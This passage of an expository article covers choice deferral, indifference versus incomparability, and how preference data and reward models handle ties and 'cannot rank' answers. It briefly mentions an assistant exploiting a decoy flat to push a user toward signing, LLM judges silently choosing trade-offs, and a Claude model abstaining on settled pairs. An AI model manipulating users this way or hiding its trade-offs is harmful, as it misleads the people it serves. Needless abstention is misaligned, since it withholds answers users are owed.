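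At the end, everyone saw one randomly selected menu again and made a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Having deferred at that menu cost winners £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

About 35% of those who could defer did so at least once, and on average they deferred at about 12 of the 26 menus. Of those who could defer, 71% were fully consistent in the choices they did make, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. The difference is statistically significant when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018), but not in either one alone.

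People who defer face an easier test. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this, the figures are 61% and 57%, so the advantage shrinks from 14 points to 4. The gap also narrows with experience. Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, and leaving out everyone's first five decisions reduces the original 14-point gap to 8.

The benefit was much larger for people who scored in the top third on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, with statements such as "I delay deciding", than for those in the bottom third.

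| Fully consistent choices | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive people | 70% | 72% |
| Indecisive people | 47% | 78% |

A difference of 31 points looks too large to come only from answering fewer questions. But people filled in the questionnaire after the experiment, so an hour of difficult headset choices may have affected how they described themselves. If the pattern is real, a "later" button mainly helps users who find decisions difficult.

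Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 92 of the 374 participants. Of these, 29 failed a comprehension quiz and five chose in a way that looked random. The other 58 deferred when the menu contained only one headset, which is odd, because deferring couldn't get them a different headset and they might pay for the delay. They made up 39% of the people in the first experiment who had passed the quiz and could defer. The second experiment had no single-headset menus to identify such people, so some of its deferrals may have the same unexplained cause. The exclusions didn't create the main result. *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports figures of 72% and 56% with everyone who passed the quiz included.

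Under dominant choice, a person defers unless one option is at least as good as all the others. This model fitted 81% of the deferring participants better than a complete ranking did, and it fitted 30% of them perfectly. The 81% is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because a complete ranking can't account for even one deferral.

A further experiment, at the University of Alicante, used lotteries instead of headsets. The 250 participants compared six lotteries, each worth €20 on average, in pairs. Only 27% of those who could defer avoided cycles altogether, compared with 21% of those who had to choose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who actually deferred, 38% avoided cycles, but this group was self-selected and had also made fewer choices that could form a cycle.

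In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, and let them put off choosing at a small expected cost. Nearly twice as many people behaved as if they had a complete, strict ranking in the last round as in the first. People rarely deferred in any round, and they didn't defer less with practice. They deferred mainly when the lotteries were complicated or when none was *stochastically dominant*, meaning at least as likely as each of the others to pay any given amount or more.

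### Four reasons to defer

In 2018, Gerasimou separated three reasons for deferral: indecisiveness, undesirable options and overload. An indecisive person follows dominant choice, deferring unless one option is at least as good as every other. Someone facing undesirable options has a complete ranking but takes the best option only if it's good enough. An overloaded person also has a complete ranking but can't apply it when the menu is too complex. People may also defer because they are waiting for information.

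Each reason predicts a different response when the menu changes.

| Why she defers | An option is added | An option is removed | An option is improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't rank A and B | She still defers, unless the new flat is better than both | She takes whichever of the two remains | A small improvement changes nothing; one that makes A better than B ends the wait |
| No flat is good enough | She takes the new flat if it is good enough | She still defers | She takes the flat once it is good enough |
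| There is too much to compare | She still defers, even if the new flat is excellent | She may choose, even if the removed flat was one she would never take | She still defers, unless the flat now stands out at a glance |
| She is waiting for a fact | She still waits, unless the new flat makes the fact irrelevant | She may still wait, even with one flat left | She still waits, unless the improvement outweighs anything the fact could show |

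None of these reasons explains why an inferior product made people in Dhar's studies more willing to buy. Dominant choice implies that adding flat C beside flat A should change nothing. Perhaps when people see that one option is better than another, they take this as evidence that it is a good buy. An assistant could exploit this by listing C next to A, which would make the user more likely to sign for A even though A is no better than before.

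Researchers sometimes define the reasons for indecision in ways that blur the distinctions between them. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) attributes indecision to small differences between options, to options that are all bad or all attractive, and to conflict between good and bad features. It treats parity as an example of the first, a difference too small to produce a preference. But the small-improvement argument is meant to show that parity persists when one option gets noticeably better.

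*The Cognitive Mechanisms of Choice Deferral*, by Oberbauer, Su and colleagues, contrasts two explanations: people stop early because they can't single out the best option, or they judge the whole set to be poor. *Decide To Defer*, a 2023 poster by Su, reports that people deferred more when options were similar and when they were poor, but low average value was the best predictor. Those who were willing to defer also did so faster when the options were poor. In Dhar's think-aloud study, by contrast, people who deferred between two close options had 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 2.2 for those who deferred when one option was clearly better. A user who closes a list of flats in seconds has probably seen nothing she likes, while one who keeps switching between two flats is more likely to be undecided. This is only a rough guide, because reading speed and interruptions also affect how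 long people take.

It also helps to let people say whether they are refusing the options or postponing the choice. A single "none of these" button would mix the two. In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, the odds of deferral were 2.78 times as high for decisions that people found more difficult, but difficulty had no connection with refusing the options. The study didn't vary difficulty deliberately, so something else could explain the link with deferral.

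People may also be more likely to put off a choice when the stakes are higher, as with a flat compared with a headset. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) treats importance as a possible reason to wait, separate from the difficulty of choosing. The vignette study found no association between importance and deferral, so this remains uncertain.

Price is another reason to wait. Evangelidis predicts that buyers will hold off more when they have seen a price fall often, because they expect it to fall again. If the rent on A has dropped twice this month, the user may clearly prefer A and be waiting for a third cut.

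Deadlines get people to decide without settling what they prefer. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which time pressure reduced deferral when the choice involved a lot of conflict, but not when it involved little. People under pressure rely more on rules that don't weigh one feature against another. If the user picks A over B with ten minutes left on a countdown, the assistant should treat that as weak evidence that she prefers it.

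### Choice overload

In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment with a jam-tasting table in a grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped at the table, 3% bought jam when it displayed 24 varieties, and 30% did when it displayed six. The result became the standard example of *choice overload*, the idea that too many options discourage people from choosing.

Later experiments didn't show a general effect. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 of them and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain those differences and found that large assortments cause more trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is demanding, when people mean to choose and not just browse, and when people are unsure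 what they want.

The last condition is directly relevant to incomplete preferences. Someone who knows what she wants is more likely to find it on a longer list, but each new undominated flat gives the flat-hunter more pairs she can't rank. Someone can also be unsure what she wants because she hasn't thought about it yet, and then her uncertainty may pass as she looks around.

Newer evidence shows little sign of choice overload on short lists. In the headset experiments, people were no more likely to defer with five headsets than with two. In the gift-card experiment, they deferred less often with four pairs of cards than with two. We can't infer much from such short lists about how people choose among 24 jams or 200 flats.

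The presence of a clear winner may matter more than the length of the list. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, quotes Chernev and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to buy from an assortment that contains a dominant option. Gerasimou then builds a model in which this happens. Each option x has a value v(x), and the chance of choosing x from menu S is

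P(x from S) = (v(x) ÷ sum of the values in S)^p

where p is at least 1. Whatever probability is left over is the chance of deferral. At p = 1, the person always chooses. At p = 2, it's as if she looked through the menu twice, picked a favourite each time, and chose only if both looks gave the same answer. Two equally good options then produce deferral half the time, and ten produce it 90% of the time.

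With p = 2, the rate of deferral can rise and fall as the menu grows. In Gerasimou's example, two options worth 10 and 0.1 lead to deferral 2% of the time. Adding a close rival worth 9.9 raises this to 51%, and then adding an outstanding option worth 100 lowers it to 29%. Gerasimou also fits the model to an experiment in which people chose films and could defer. It often does better than models that give "no choice" a fixed value.

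The model still doesn't describe the flat-hunter correctly, because it gives each option a single value. If that value is the total of her two scores, which is 11 for A and B and 11.8 for A+, the model predicts 50% deferral at {A, B} and 49.9% at {A+, B}. Such a small drop would look just like incomparability. But the model also predicts 49.9% deferral at {A, A+}, where she in fact takes A+. An assistant therefore learns little from deferral at {A+, B} unless it also knows what she does at {A, A+}.

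The model also assumes that people always take an option when it's the only one available. This isolates the effect of difficult comparisons, as Gerasimou intends, but it means that adding an inferior product can only increase deferral in the model, whereas Dhar found that doing so reduced it.

### When a user leaves without choosing

An assistant should first check whether she would take any of the flats on its own and then change one thing at a time. Several causes can apply at once, and each sign below makes one cause more likely but doesn't prove it.

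| Possible cause | Sign that tells it apart | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| She can't rank the best flats | She would take either A or B alone, defers when both are available, still defers at {A+, B}, and readily takes A+ over A | Explain what each flat is better at, keep both available and mention any real deadline |
| No flat is good enough | She turns flats down even one at a time, often quickly | Ask what is missing and search again |
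| There is too much to compare | She chooses once the same good flats appear in a shorter list | Remove dominated flats and simplify the descriptions |
| She is waiting for a fact | She keeps returning to one detail, or can say what would settle the choice | Find the fact or arrange a visit |
| She expects a better offer | She knows which flat she prefers but is watching for new listings or a lower rent | Tell her how quickly similar flats go and whether rents are falling |
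| She made a slip or misread the question | She chooses without trouble when the same flats come up again | Record nothing until she has seen them a second time |

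## Asking questions that let the user say "I cannot rank these"

An assistant can show a user two flats and ask which she prefers, rather than wait to see whether she walks away from a list. What it learns depends on the answers it lets her give. Here is how the flat-hunter would answer about four pairs, including flat A and an identical flat one floor up.

| Answers on offer | A or its twin | A or B | A+ or B | A+ or A |
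|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | picks either | picks either | picks either | A+ |
| First, second, tie | tie | tie | tie | A+ |
| Graded scale | middle | middle | middle | A+ slightly better |
| First, second, equal, cannot rank | equal | cannot rank | cannot rank | A+ |

With the first three formats, her answer about A and B looks the same as her answer about A and its twin, although she is indifferent only between the twins. A forced choice loses the most information, because a single pick of A over B also looks like a preference. With a tie button, the assistant could still run the small-improvement test to find the difference, but a model with one score per flat can't use the result.

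Graded scales record how strong a preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on labels that run from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". The middle label covers both people who find two answers about equal and people who are unsure which is better. The model gives each answer one score and predicts the middle label when the two scores are close.

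That can't describe the flat-hunter. Let t be the largest score gap that still produces a middle answer. She prefers A+ to A and A to A−, so each of those gaps is larger than t, and A+ must score more than 2t above A−. But she gives a middle answer when she compares B with A+ or with A−, so both must score within t of B, and they can be at most 2t apart.

Some scales have no middle option. *CARE* (2026) includes a template for AI judges that bans ties and tells the judge to choose "slightly better" when two answers are very close. Such a scale would record a weak preference even if the flat-hunter had no preference between A and B.

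Drago and colleagues build their model on the four answers in the last row. These answers don't show why she can't rank a pair. Drago and colleagues note that the cause may be an ambiguous question, missing information or a conflict between objectives, but they model only the conflict. Offering four options also doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge", and the last option combines judging both answers to be bad with being unable to judge them.

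An "I cannot rank these" option also doesn't help if the judge won't use it. Developers often have language models make these comparisons. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 1,345 pairs in which each answer was better on some criteria. The models could label a pair "equal" or "underdetermined", and their instructions banned majority voting across criteria. With reasoning switched off, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of these conflicts. Whenever a model made the same choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it had picked the one that won on more criteria. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements in a related test. But when the instructions didn't say how to trade off the criteria, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner without stating its own trade-off in 30% of 400 conflicts.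 An assistant that compares flats for a user could likewise decide that a short commute outweighs nearby friends without telling her.

### What forced answers hide

Suppose 1,000 users each choose once between A and B, and the votes split evenly. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such a record fits very different groups of people. These are the three extremes:

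| The users | Same user, asked twice, gives different answers | Would press "cannot rank" |
|---|---|---|
| All waver at random between preferring A and preferring B | half the time | never |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | never | never |
| None can rank the flats, so each tosses a coin | half the time | always |

Asking people twice identifies the second group, and adding an "I cannot rank these" button identifies the third, so a developer needs both to separate all three. The developer would want to treat the groups differently, by averaging out the noise in the first, personalising for the second and asking the third more questions. In this model, people press the button for ties and refusals as well as incomparability, so the developer would still need another question to tell an incomparable pair, such as A and B, from a tied pair, such as A and its twin.

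Developers who do get undecided answers often discard them or count them as half a vote for each side. *Indecision Modeling* reports an experiment that tested both shortcuts. In 15 cases, 62 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney or asked for a coin toss. Another 60 people had to pick a patient. This forced group gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient. In the first group, the figure was 89% when undecided answers were discarded and 77% when they were counted as half-votes. Both differences from the forced group are statistically significant.

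If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the undecided answers would have to go to the more popular patient to match the result from the group that was forced to choose. So people who ask for a coin toss aren't necessarily balanced between the options. One reason, according to moral psychology research that *Indecision Modeling* cites, may be that they don't want to "play god" and would rather something else took responsibility.

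Someone who has to choose may also fall back on a rule. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, eight participants explained hard decisions by a single prominent feature, such as the years of life a patient would gain. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people who did something similar when they were undecided. The learning program gave their top priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. Its decisions were slightly worse on average, but the worst ones lost 17% of the value at stake.

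Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report indecision. In a setting with a moderate amount of it, the error in the learned weights, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced answers it was still 0.16 after 100, even though those answers followed the program's assumptions exactly. (The advantage disappeared when people were undecided about nearly everything.)

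A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict, but that may not justify cutting the four answers to three. The program already knew every feature of every option, so it could usually work out which kind of indecision the answer meant. An assistant that knows the flats' two scores could do this too, but not one that is still finding out what the user cares about. The simulated people also had definite weights for the program to find, unlike the flat-hunter.

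### What a tie means in AI preference data

Much of the public data on what people like in AI answers comes from arenas such as Chatbot Arena, where a visitor asks two anonymous chatbots a question and votes for one or declares a draw. The site then updates the chatbots' ratings, much as in chess, and a draw moves the two ratings closer together. If an assistant rated flats this way, the user's ties between A and B and between A+ and B would move the ratings of A and A+ towards B's, and therefore towards each other, although she prefers A+ to A.

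In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted that a draw means the two options are equal. They studied about 160,000 votes from three collections, of which roughly 30–40% were draws. When they stopped updating the ratings after draws, predictions of later votes improved by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though those votes still included draws. On one collection, for example, accuracy with the Elo rating system rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference.

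Draws depended more on the question than on the gap between the two chatbots' ratings. They were 37% more likely for questions that an AI model rated as very easy, and 35% more likely for those it rated as most objective. The gap hardly mattered, except that draws were slightly rarer in the tenth of pairings where it was largest.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports a much lower tie rate, with a median of 11.4% among pairs of chatbots that had at least 200 decisive votes. The ballot probably explains most of the gap, because some arenas have separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Of the votes behind *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", or 35.7% together. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) gives 20.5% and 11.4% for single-question votes in Search Arena, or 31.9% together. Both totals fall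 within the range that Tang and colleagues report, so they probably counted both kinds of vote as draws.

Ties alone still make up about a fifth of the votes, well above Lee's 11.4%. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also found that 20.4% of 1.37 million votes were ties. But Lee's figure is a median across pairs, and a pair needs many decisive votes to be included, which favours pairs with a clear winner.

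The two studies also disagree about whether ties are more common between evenly matched chatbots. Lee found that the median tie rate rose to 21.1% among pairs where the winner took at most 60% of the decisive votes. Combining "tie" and "both are bad" votes would weaken such a pattern, because two bad answers needn't come from evenly matched chatbots, but it wouldn't hide it. If "both are bad" stayed at 17% while ties fell from 21% to 11%, the combined rate would still fall from 38% to 28%. Lee measured closeness by the votes between the two chatbots themselves, which is more direct than comparing overall ratings, but the main sample has only 34 pairs, six of them close. It is therefore unsettled how well ties indicate that two chatbots are closely matched. Ties are clearly a poor record of equality, since a voter may press the button because both answers are right, because both are useless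 or because she can't weigh one against the other.

### Having no view and having two

Some answers don't come from a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the responses of annotators, the people who rate AI outputs for training, into four classes:

- *Non-attitudes*: the annotator has no view and answers because someone asked.
- *Constructed preferences*: the annotator puts a view together on the spot from whatever stands out.
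- *Measurement artifacts*: the answer comes from a misreading or a faulty questionnaire.
- *Genuine preferences*: the annotator holds a real view, although it may not be fully settled.

They propose to tell these apart by checking whether people answer consistently when a question is repeated later, when it is reworded or reordered, and across related questions. They ran the first two checks. In PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. All 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

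The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. There may be a simpler explanation, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The choice of annotators clearly matters a great deal, but the flipped verdicts don't establish which verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open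 whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

The flat-hunter could fail these tests too. If she had to score flat B out of 100, she might think about her commute on Monday and her friends on Thursday, and give different scores. Something similar may have happened with the PRISM annotator who read an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference. But the reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may value both balance and frankness without having a fixed way to trade them off. Filtering out people who score inconsistently would remove some who know what they care about.

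A "cannot rank" button lets a user with conflicting values answer consistently, because she can press it every time she is asked. A user with no view might also press it every time, so the assistant has to ask why as well. As with Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness, the difference affects what the assistant should do next. If the choice is between flats, a visit may help a user who has no view of them yet, but it is unlikely to resolve a conflict of values.

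### A questioning procedure

The following steps combine these ideas with the small-improvement test:

1. Offer four answers: the first flat, the second, "equally good" and "I can't rank these".
2. After either of the last two, improve one flat slightly and ask again, then do the same with the other flat. Check each time that she prefers the improved flat to the original.
3. Bring some pairs back a few days later, in the opposite order.
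4. Ask what speaks for each flat, and check the reasons against another question.

The reasons come last because going through every feature can make a choice harder, as Dhar found when students rated the features first.

Suppose flats A, B and C are on the market. The flat-hunter prefers both A and B to C, but says she can't rank A and B. She prefers A+ to A and B+, at (4.4, 7.4), to B, but can't rank A+ against B or B+ against A. Later in the week she still can't rank A and B, and says that A has the shorter commute and B is near her friends. The assistant then asks what she would do if B suited her working life as well as A does. She says she would take B, which fits the reasons she gave.

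If she had called A and B "equally good" at the start, the second step would have corrected the label. Other users would give different patterns of answers, and each interpretation below is only the most likely one for its pattern.

| A or B | A+ or B | A or B, later | Her reasons | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A+ | Equal | "There's nothing in it" | Indifferent, or close enough to treat as indifferent |
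| Cannot rank | Cannot rank | Cannot rank | The commute against her friends | Conflicting values |
| Cannot rank | Cannot rank | B | "I tried the train and it's fine" | She was missing a fact |
| Cannot rank | B | A | None, or new ones each time | No settled view yet |
| Cannot rank | A+ | Cannot rank | The commute against her friends | A close call, or too large an improvement; try a smaller one |

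The flat-hunter answered ten questions about three flats, whereas forced choices would have taken only three questions. The assistant should therefore follow up only on pairs that could change its advice. It has no reason to ask more about flat C.

### When people press the button to save effort

Users can also choose "I can't rank these" just to skip a question quickly. People used such an option for about 3% of comparisons in Nielsen and Rigotti's main sample but for 30% in the kidney experiment, where the patients were hypothetical. Some people in the kidney experiment surely found the choices painful, so laziness doesn't explain all of the 30%.

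Language models can also overuse the option. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), offering an explicit "uncertain" answer helped a Claude model recognise pairs that the stated preferences left open, but it also led the model to abstain on pairs that those preferences settled.

Clear instructions are the easiest remedy. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) told annotators not to use ties to avoid deciding, and not to force a distinction they couldn't feel. The wording is sensible, but it relies on annotators to follow it in good faith.

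A small penalty for answering "can't rank" gives people a reason to think first. Gerasimou's participants, for example, lost 30p if they put off a choice. The procedure above already has a penalty, because an undecided answer leads to more questions. "Equally good" should lead to the same number of questions, or a user in a hurry will choose that instead. She could also avoid the extra questions by naming a flat at random. That would do more harm than answering "can't rank" without thinking, which leaves both flats on her list, because a random pick may remove the one she would have chosen. The penalty should therefore stay small, and the assistant should also repeat some of the questions she answered firmly.

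Another remedy is Nielsen and Rigotti's payment by prediction. An assistant can imitate it by using her answers to choose which flats she visits, so a careless answer could waste her Saturday morning.

Response times are a rough check on whether she has compared the options. If she answers before she could have read both descriptions, she probably hasn't. But someone who has been torn between A and B for weeks will also answer at once. The assistant could compare her response time with the time she takes on easy pairs, such as A and C, to decide which pairs to ask about again. It can also include the pair A+ and A, where answering "I can't rank these" would suggest that she isn't reading.

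The assistant can show her the pair again later without guessing why she pressed the button. If she was tired or in a hurry, or has since made up her mind, she may well rank the two flats when they appear on their own. Until then, the assistant should keep both on her list and treat her first "I can't rank these" as provisional.

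## Fitting a model to the answers

Even a patient user will compare only a few of the flats on the market. To predict her preferences about the others, the assistant has to fit a model that links her answers to what it knows about each flat. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each flat a single score. When her preferences are incomplete, this model can misrepresent them even if she answers thousands of questions without making a mistake.

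### Three pairs that one score can't fit

Suppose the flat-hunter has to pick a flat from every pair. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who copes with incomparable options by weighing her two utilities afresh each time. Let W be the weight she puts on working life on a given occasion. Let d_w be flat x's lead over flat y on working life and d_h its lead on home life, either of which can be negative. She picks x when

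W × d_w + (1 − W) × d_h > 0.

Benavoli and colleagues draw W from a beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1. It has a mean t and a strength s, and W varies less when s is larger. When s is large, W is roughly normal, with mean t and standard deviation τ = √(t(1 − t) ÷ s).

The left side of the inequality equals d_h + W × (d_w − d_h), so it is roughly normal too. Its mean is t × d_w + (1 − t) × d_h, and its standard deviation is τ × |d_w − d_h|. The chance that it is positive is therefore

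P(x over y) ≈ Φ( [t × d_w + (1 − t) × d_h] ÷ [τ × |d_w − d_h|] ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is Lemma 4 in their paper. The top of the fraction is x's lead at her average weight. The bottom is the noise, which grows as the two scores pull further apart.

With t = 0.5 and s = 10, τ is about 0.16, and the flats give these figures:

| Pair | Lead at equal weights | Gap between the two leads | Chance of picking the first flat |
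|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 8 | 50% |
| A+ or B | 0.4 | 8 | 62% |
| A+ or A | 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| A or M | 0.5 | 4 | 79% |

A+ leads both A and B by 0.4 on average. It always beats A, because it is better at every weight, but it beats B only when W is above 0.45.

No Bradley–Terry scores fit the first three rows. The even split means A and B have the same score. To beat B 62% of the time, A+ must score about half a point higher than B. That also puts it about half a point above A, so the model predicts she picks A+ over A only 62% of the time.

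The same problem affects any model, not just Bradley–Terry, that scores each option with a single number and makes the chance of picking one option over another rise with the difference between their scores. Every such model implies *strong stochastic transitivity*. If someone picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they must pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. This is because the score gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z, neither of which is negative. She picks A+ over A every time and A over B half the time, so under any such model she would have to pick A+ over B every time.

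If the assistant fits the model anyway, with equal numbers of answers for the three pairs, the best-fitting scores predict that the user will choose A over B 36% of the time, A+ over B 77% and A+ over A 86%. The user's answers were evenly split between A and B, but the model predicts B nearly twice as often as A, only because the user kept choosing A+ over A. More answers of the same kind would make the assistant more confident in this mistake.

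Benavoli and colleagues' formula fits all the rows, but they call t the weight she intends to use, which could mislead readers into thinking she has a hidden complete ranking with A+ just above B. If she can't rank the two, t only describes how she picks when she has to. A user who has a favourite weight but applies it inconsistently would make the same picks. An assistant that has only forced choices can therefore use the formula to predict her next pick, but not to conclude that she prefers A+ to B.

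### Adding ties

Statisticians have long known that the Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for a draw. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold, here written θ, that a lead must clear before it counts:

P(x over y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y) − θ)).

The chance of a tie is 1 minus the two flats' chances of winning. With θ = 0.5 and equal scores, each flat wins 38% of the time and they tie 24% of the time. Roger Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which also makes ties most likely when the scores are equal.

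Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, applied the threshold to language models by modifying direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. The standard method treats one answer in every pair as the winner, so it keeps pushing the scores of two equally good answers apart. In the modified version, a tie pulls the two answers' scores together if they differ and otherwise changes nothing.

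They trained two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, on sets of 20,000 comparisons, of which 0% to 30% were ties. The modified method was better than the standard one at picking the preferred answer, including on data without ties. But their own test set held 1,500 pairs, none tied, so the improvement is little evidence of whether the method predicts ties well.

Their definition of a tie also shows how conflict between qualities can disappear before anyone fits a model. Two answers counted as tied if they had the same overall quality score, a weighted combination of marks for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well the answer indicated the certainty of its claims. An answer that was more helpful but less honest than another could therefore tie with it. By the same method, A and B would tie at 11.

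A threshold doesn't turn ties into incomparability, for the reason given earlier about graded scales. Allowing for random error doesn't make a single score fit the user's answers. If she usually prefers A+ to A and A to A−, and usually says "tie" for A+ and B, the model predicts that she usually prefers B to A−, but she can't rank those two either.

### A model with a "cannot rank" answer

Drago and colleagues keep the exponential form of Bradley–Terry but give each flat several utilities and each question four possible answers. With the two flat scores and the leads d_w and d_h from before, the answers score as follows:

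- Prefers x: (d_w + d_h) ÷ 2
- Prefers y: −(d_w + d_h) ÷ 2
- Equally good: α
- Cannot rank: γ × |d_w − d_h| ÷ √2 + β

The chance of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. The parameter α sets how readily she calls flats equal, β sets how readily she says she can't rank them, regardless of what the flats are like, and γ sets how much conflict increases her readiness to say she can't rank them. With more than two utilities, the last score uses the standard deviation of the leads times the square root of the number of leads. For two leads, this equals |d_w − d_h| ÷ √2.

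For A against B, the leads are 4 and −4. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the four scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 × 8 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.83. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, which add up to 20.57, so the chance of "cannot rank" is 16.92 ÷ 20.57, or about 82%. Other pairs work the same way:

| Pair | Prefers first | Prefers second | Equally good | Cannot rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
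| A+ or B | 7% | 3% | 8% | 82% |
| A+ or A | 31% | 14% | 34% | 21% |
| A or its twin | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

The model correctly predicts that the small improvement hardly changes her answer about B. Its predictions in the last two rows are poor, since she always prefers A+ to A and always calls the twins equal. The problem is scale, because a lead of 0.4 has little effect in an exponential model. If the assistant multiplies both utilities by 20 and raises α to 4, the model predicts that she prefers A+ to A 98% of the time, calls the twins equal 95% of the time, and almost never ranks A or A+ against B. With those settings, the model's most likely answer is correct for all fifteen pairs on her list.

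A lower γ describes a user who accepts more trades. For large differences, a preference for x is more likely than "cannot rank" when (d_w + d_h) ÷ 2 is greater than γ × |d_w − d_h| ÷ √2. At γ = 0.5, this is true exactly when x scores higher both with 15% of the weight on working life and with 85%. The model therefore describes someone who would give up a point of home life for about six points of working life. As γ rises towards 1 ÷ √2, about 0.71, the acceptable trades disappear and only the flat-hunter's strict rule remains.

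Drago and colleagues ask any model of this kind to meet four conditions, all about the likeliest answer in extreme cases:

- x is far better by every utility: "prefers x".
- x is far worse by every utility: "prefers y".
- The two options don't differ: "equally good".
- The leads are large, equal in size and not all in the same direction: "cannot rank".

Their model meets these conditions when α is positive, β is zero or less, and γ is large enough. With two utilities, any positive γ is large enough, and with three, γ must exceed about 0.31. They also consider requiring that a preference be more likely than "cannot rank" whenever one option is at least as good by every utility and better by one. This limits γ to at most about 0.71 for two utilities and 0.61 for three. With four or more, the upper limit is no higher than the lower one, so no γ meets all the requirements. This happens because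 the "cannot rank" score measures how unequal the leads are, even when they all favour the same flat.

### Why the fit can get stuck

An assistant fits the model by minimising a loss. The loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the difference between the scores, so with simple scoring functions a program can reach the minimum by repeatedly adjusting the model to reduce the loss. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their four conditions can have a convex loss for every answer.

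The proof uses pairs where x gains g points on work and loses g points at home, with g ranging from very negative to very positive. It assumes that all four losses are convex along this line.

1. At both ends "cannot rank" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability stays above a quarter and its loss levels off. A bowl that levels off at both ends is flat. The probability is therefore the same number p all along the line, including at g = 0.
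2. At g = 0 the likeliest answer is "equally good", so its probability there is above p, and p is below a half.
3. If the probability of "equally good" settled above zero at one end, its loss could never rise on the way there. The answer would then be at least as likely at that end as in the middle, and so likelier than "cannot rank", which the fourth condition forbids. Its probability must fall to zero at both ends.
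4. At the ends, the two preferences share what is left, 1 − p, which is more than a half. Neither can reach p, so both stay above zero. Their losses level off at both ends too, and both probabilities are constant.
5. Three of the four probabilities are now constant, so the fourth must be as well. "Equally good" has probability zero at the ends and hence also in the middle, where it was supposed to be the likeliest answer.

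In Drago and colleagues' model, only the "cannot rank" answers make fitting difficult. A descent algorithm may stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one, and the guaranteed accuracy then includes an extra error that grows with the share of "cannot rank" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two utilities, Drago and colleagues show how to find the global minimum by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three open. In practice, a developer would probably start the fit from several random points and keep the best result.

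### What the answers pin down

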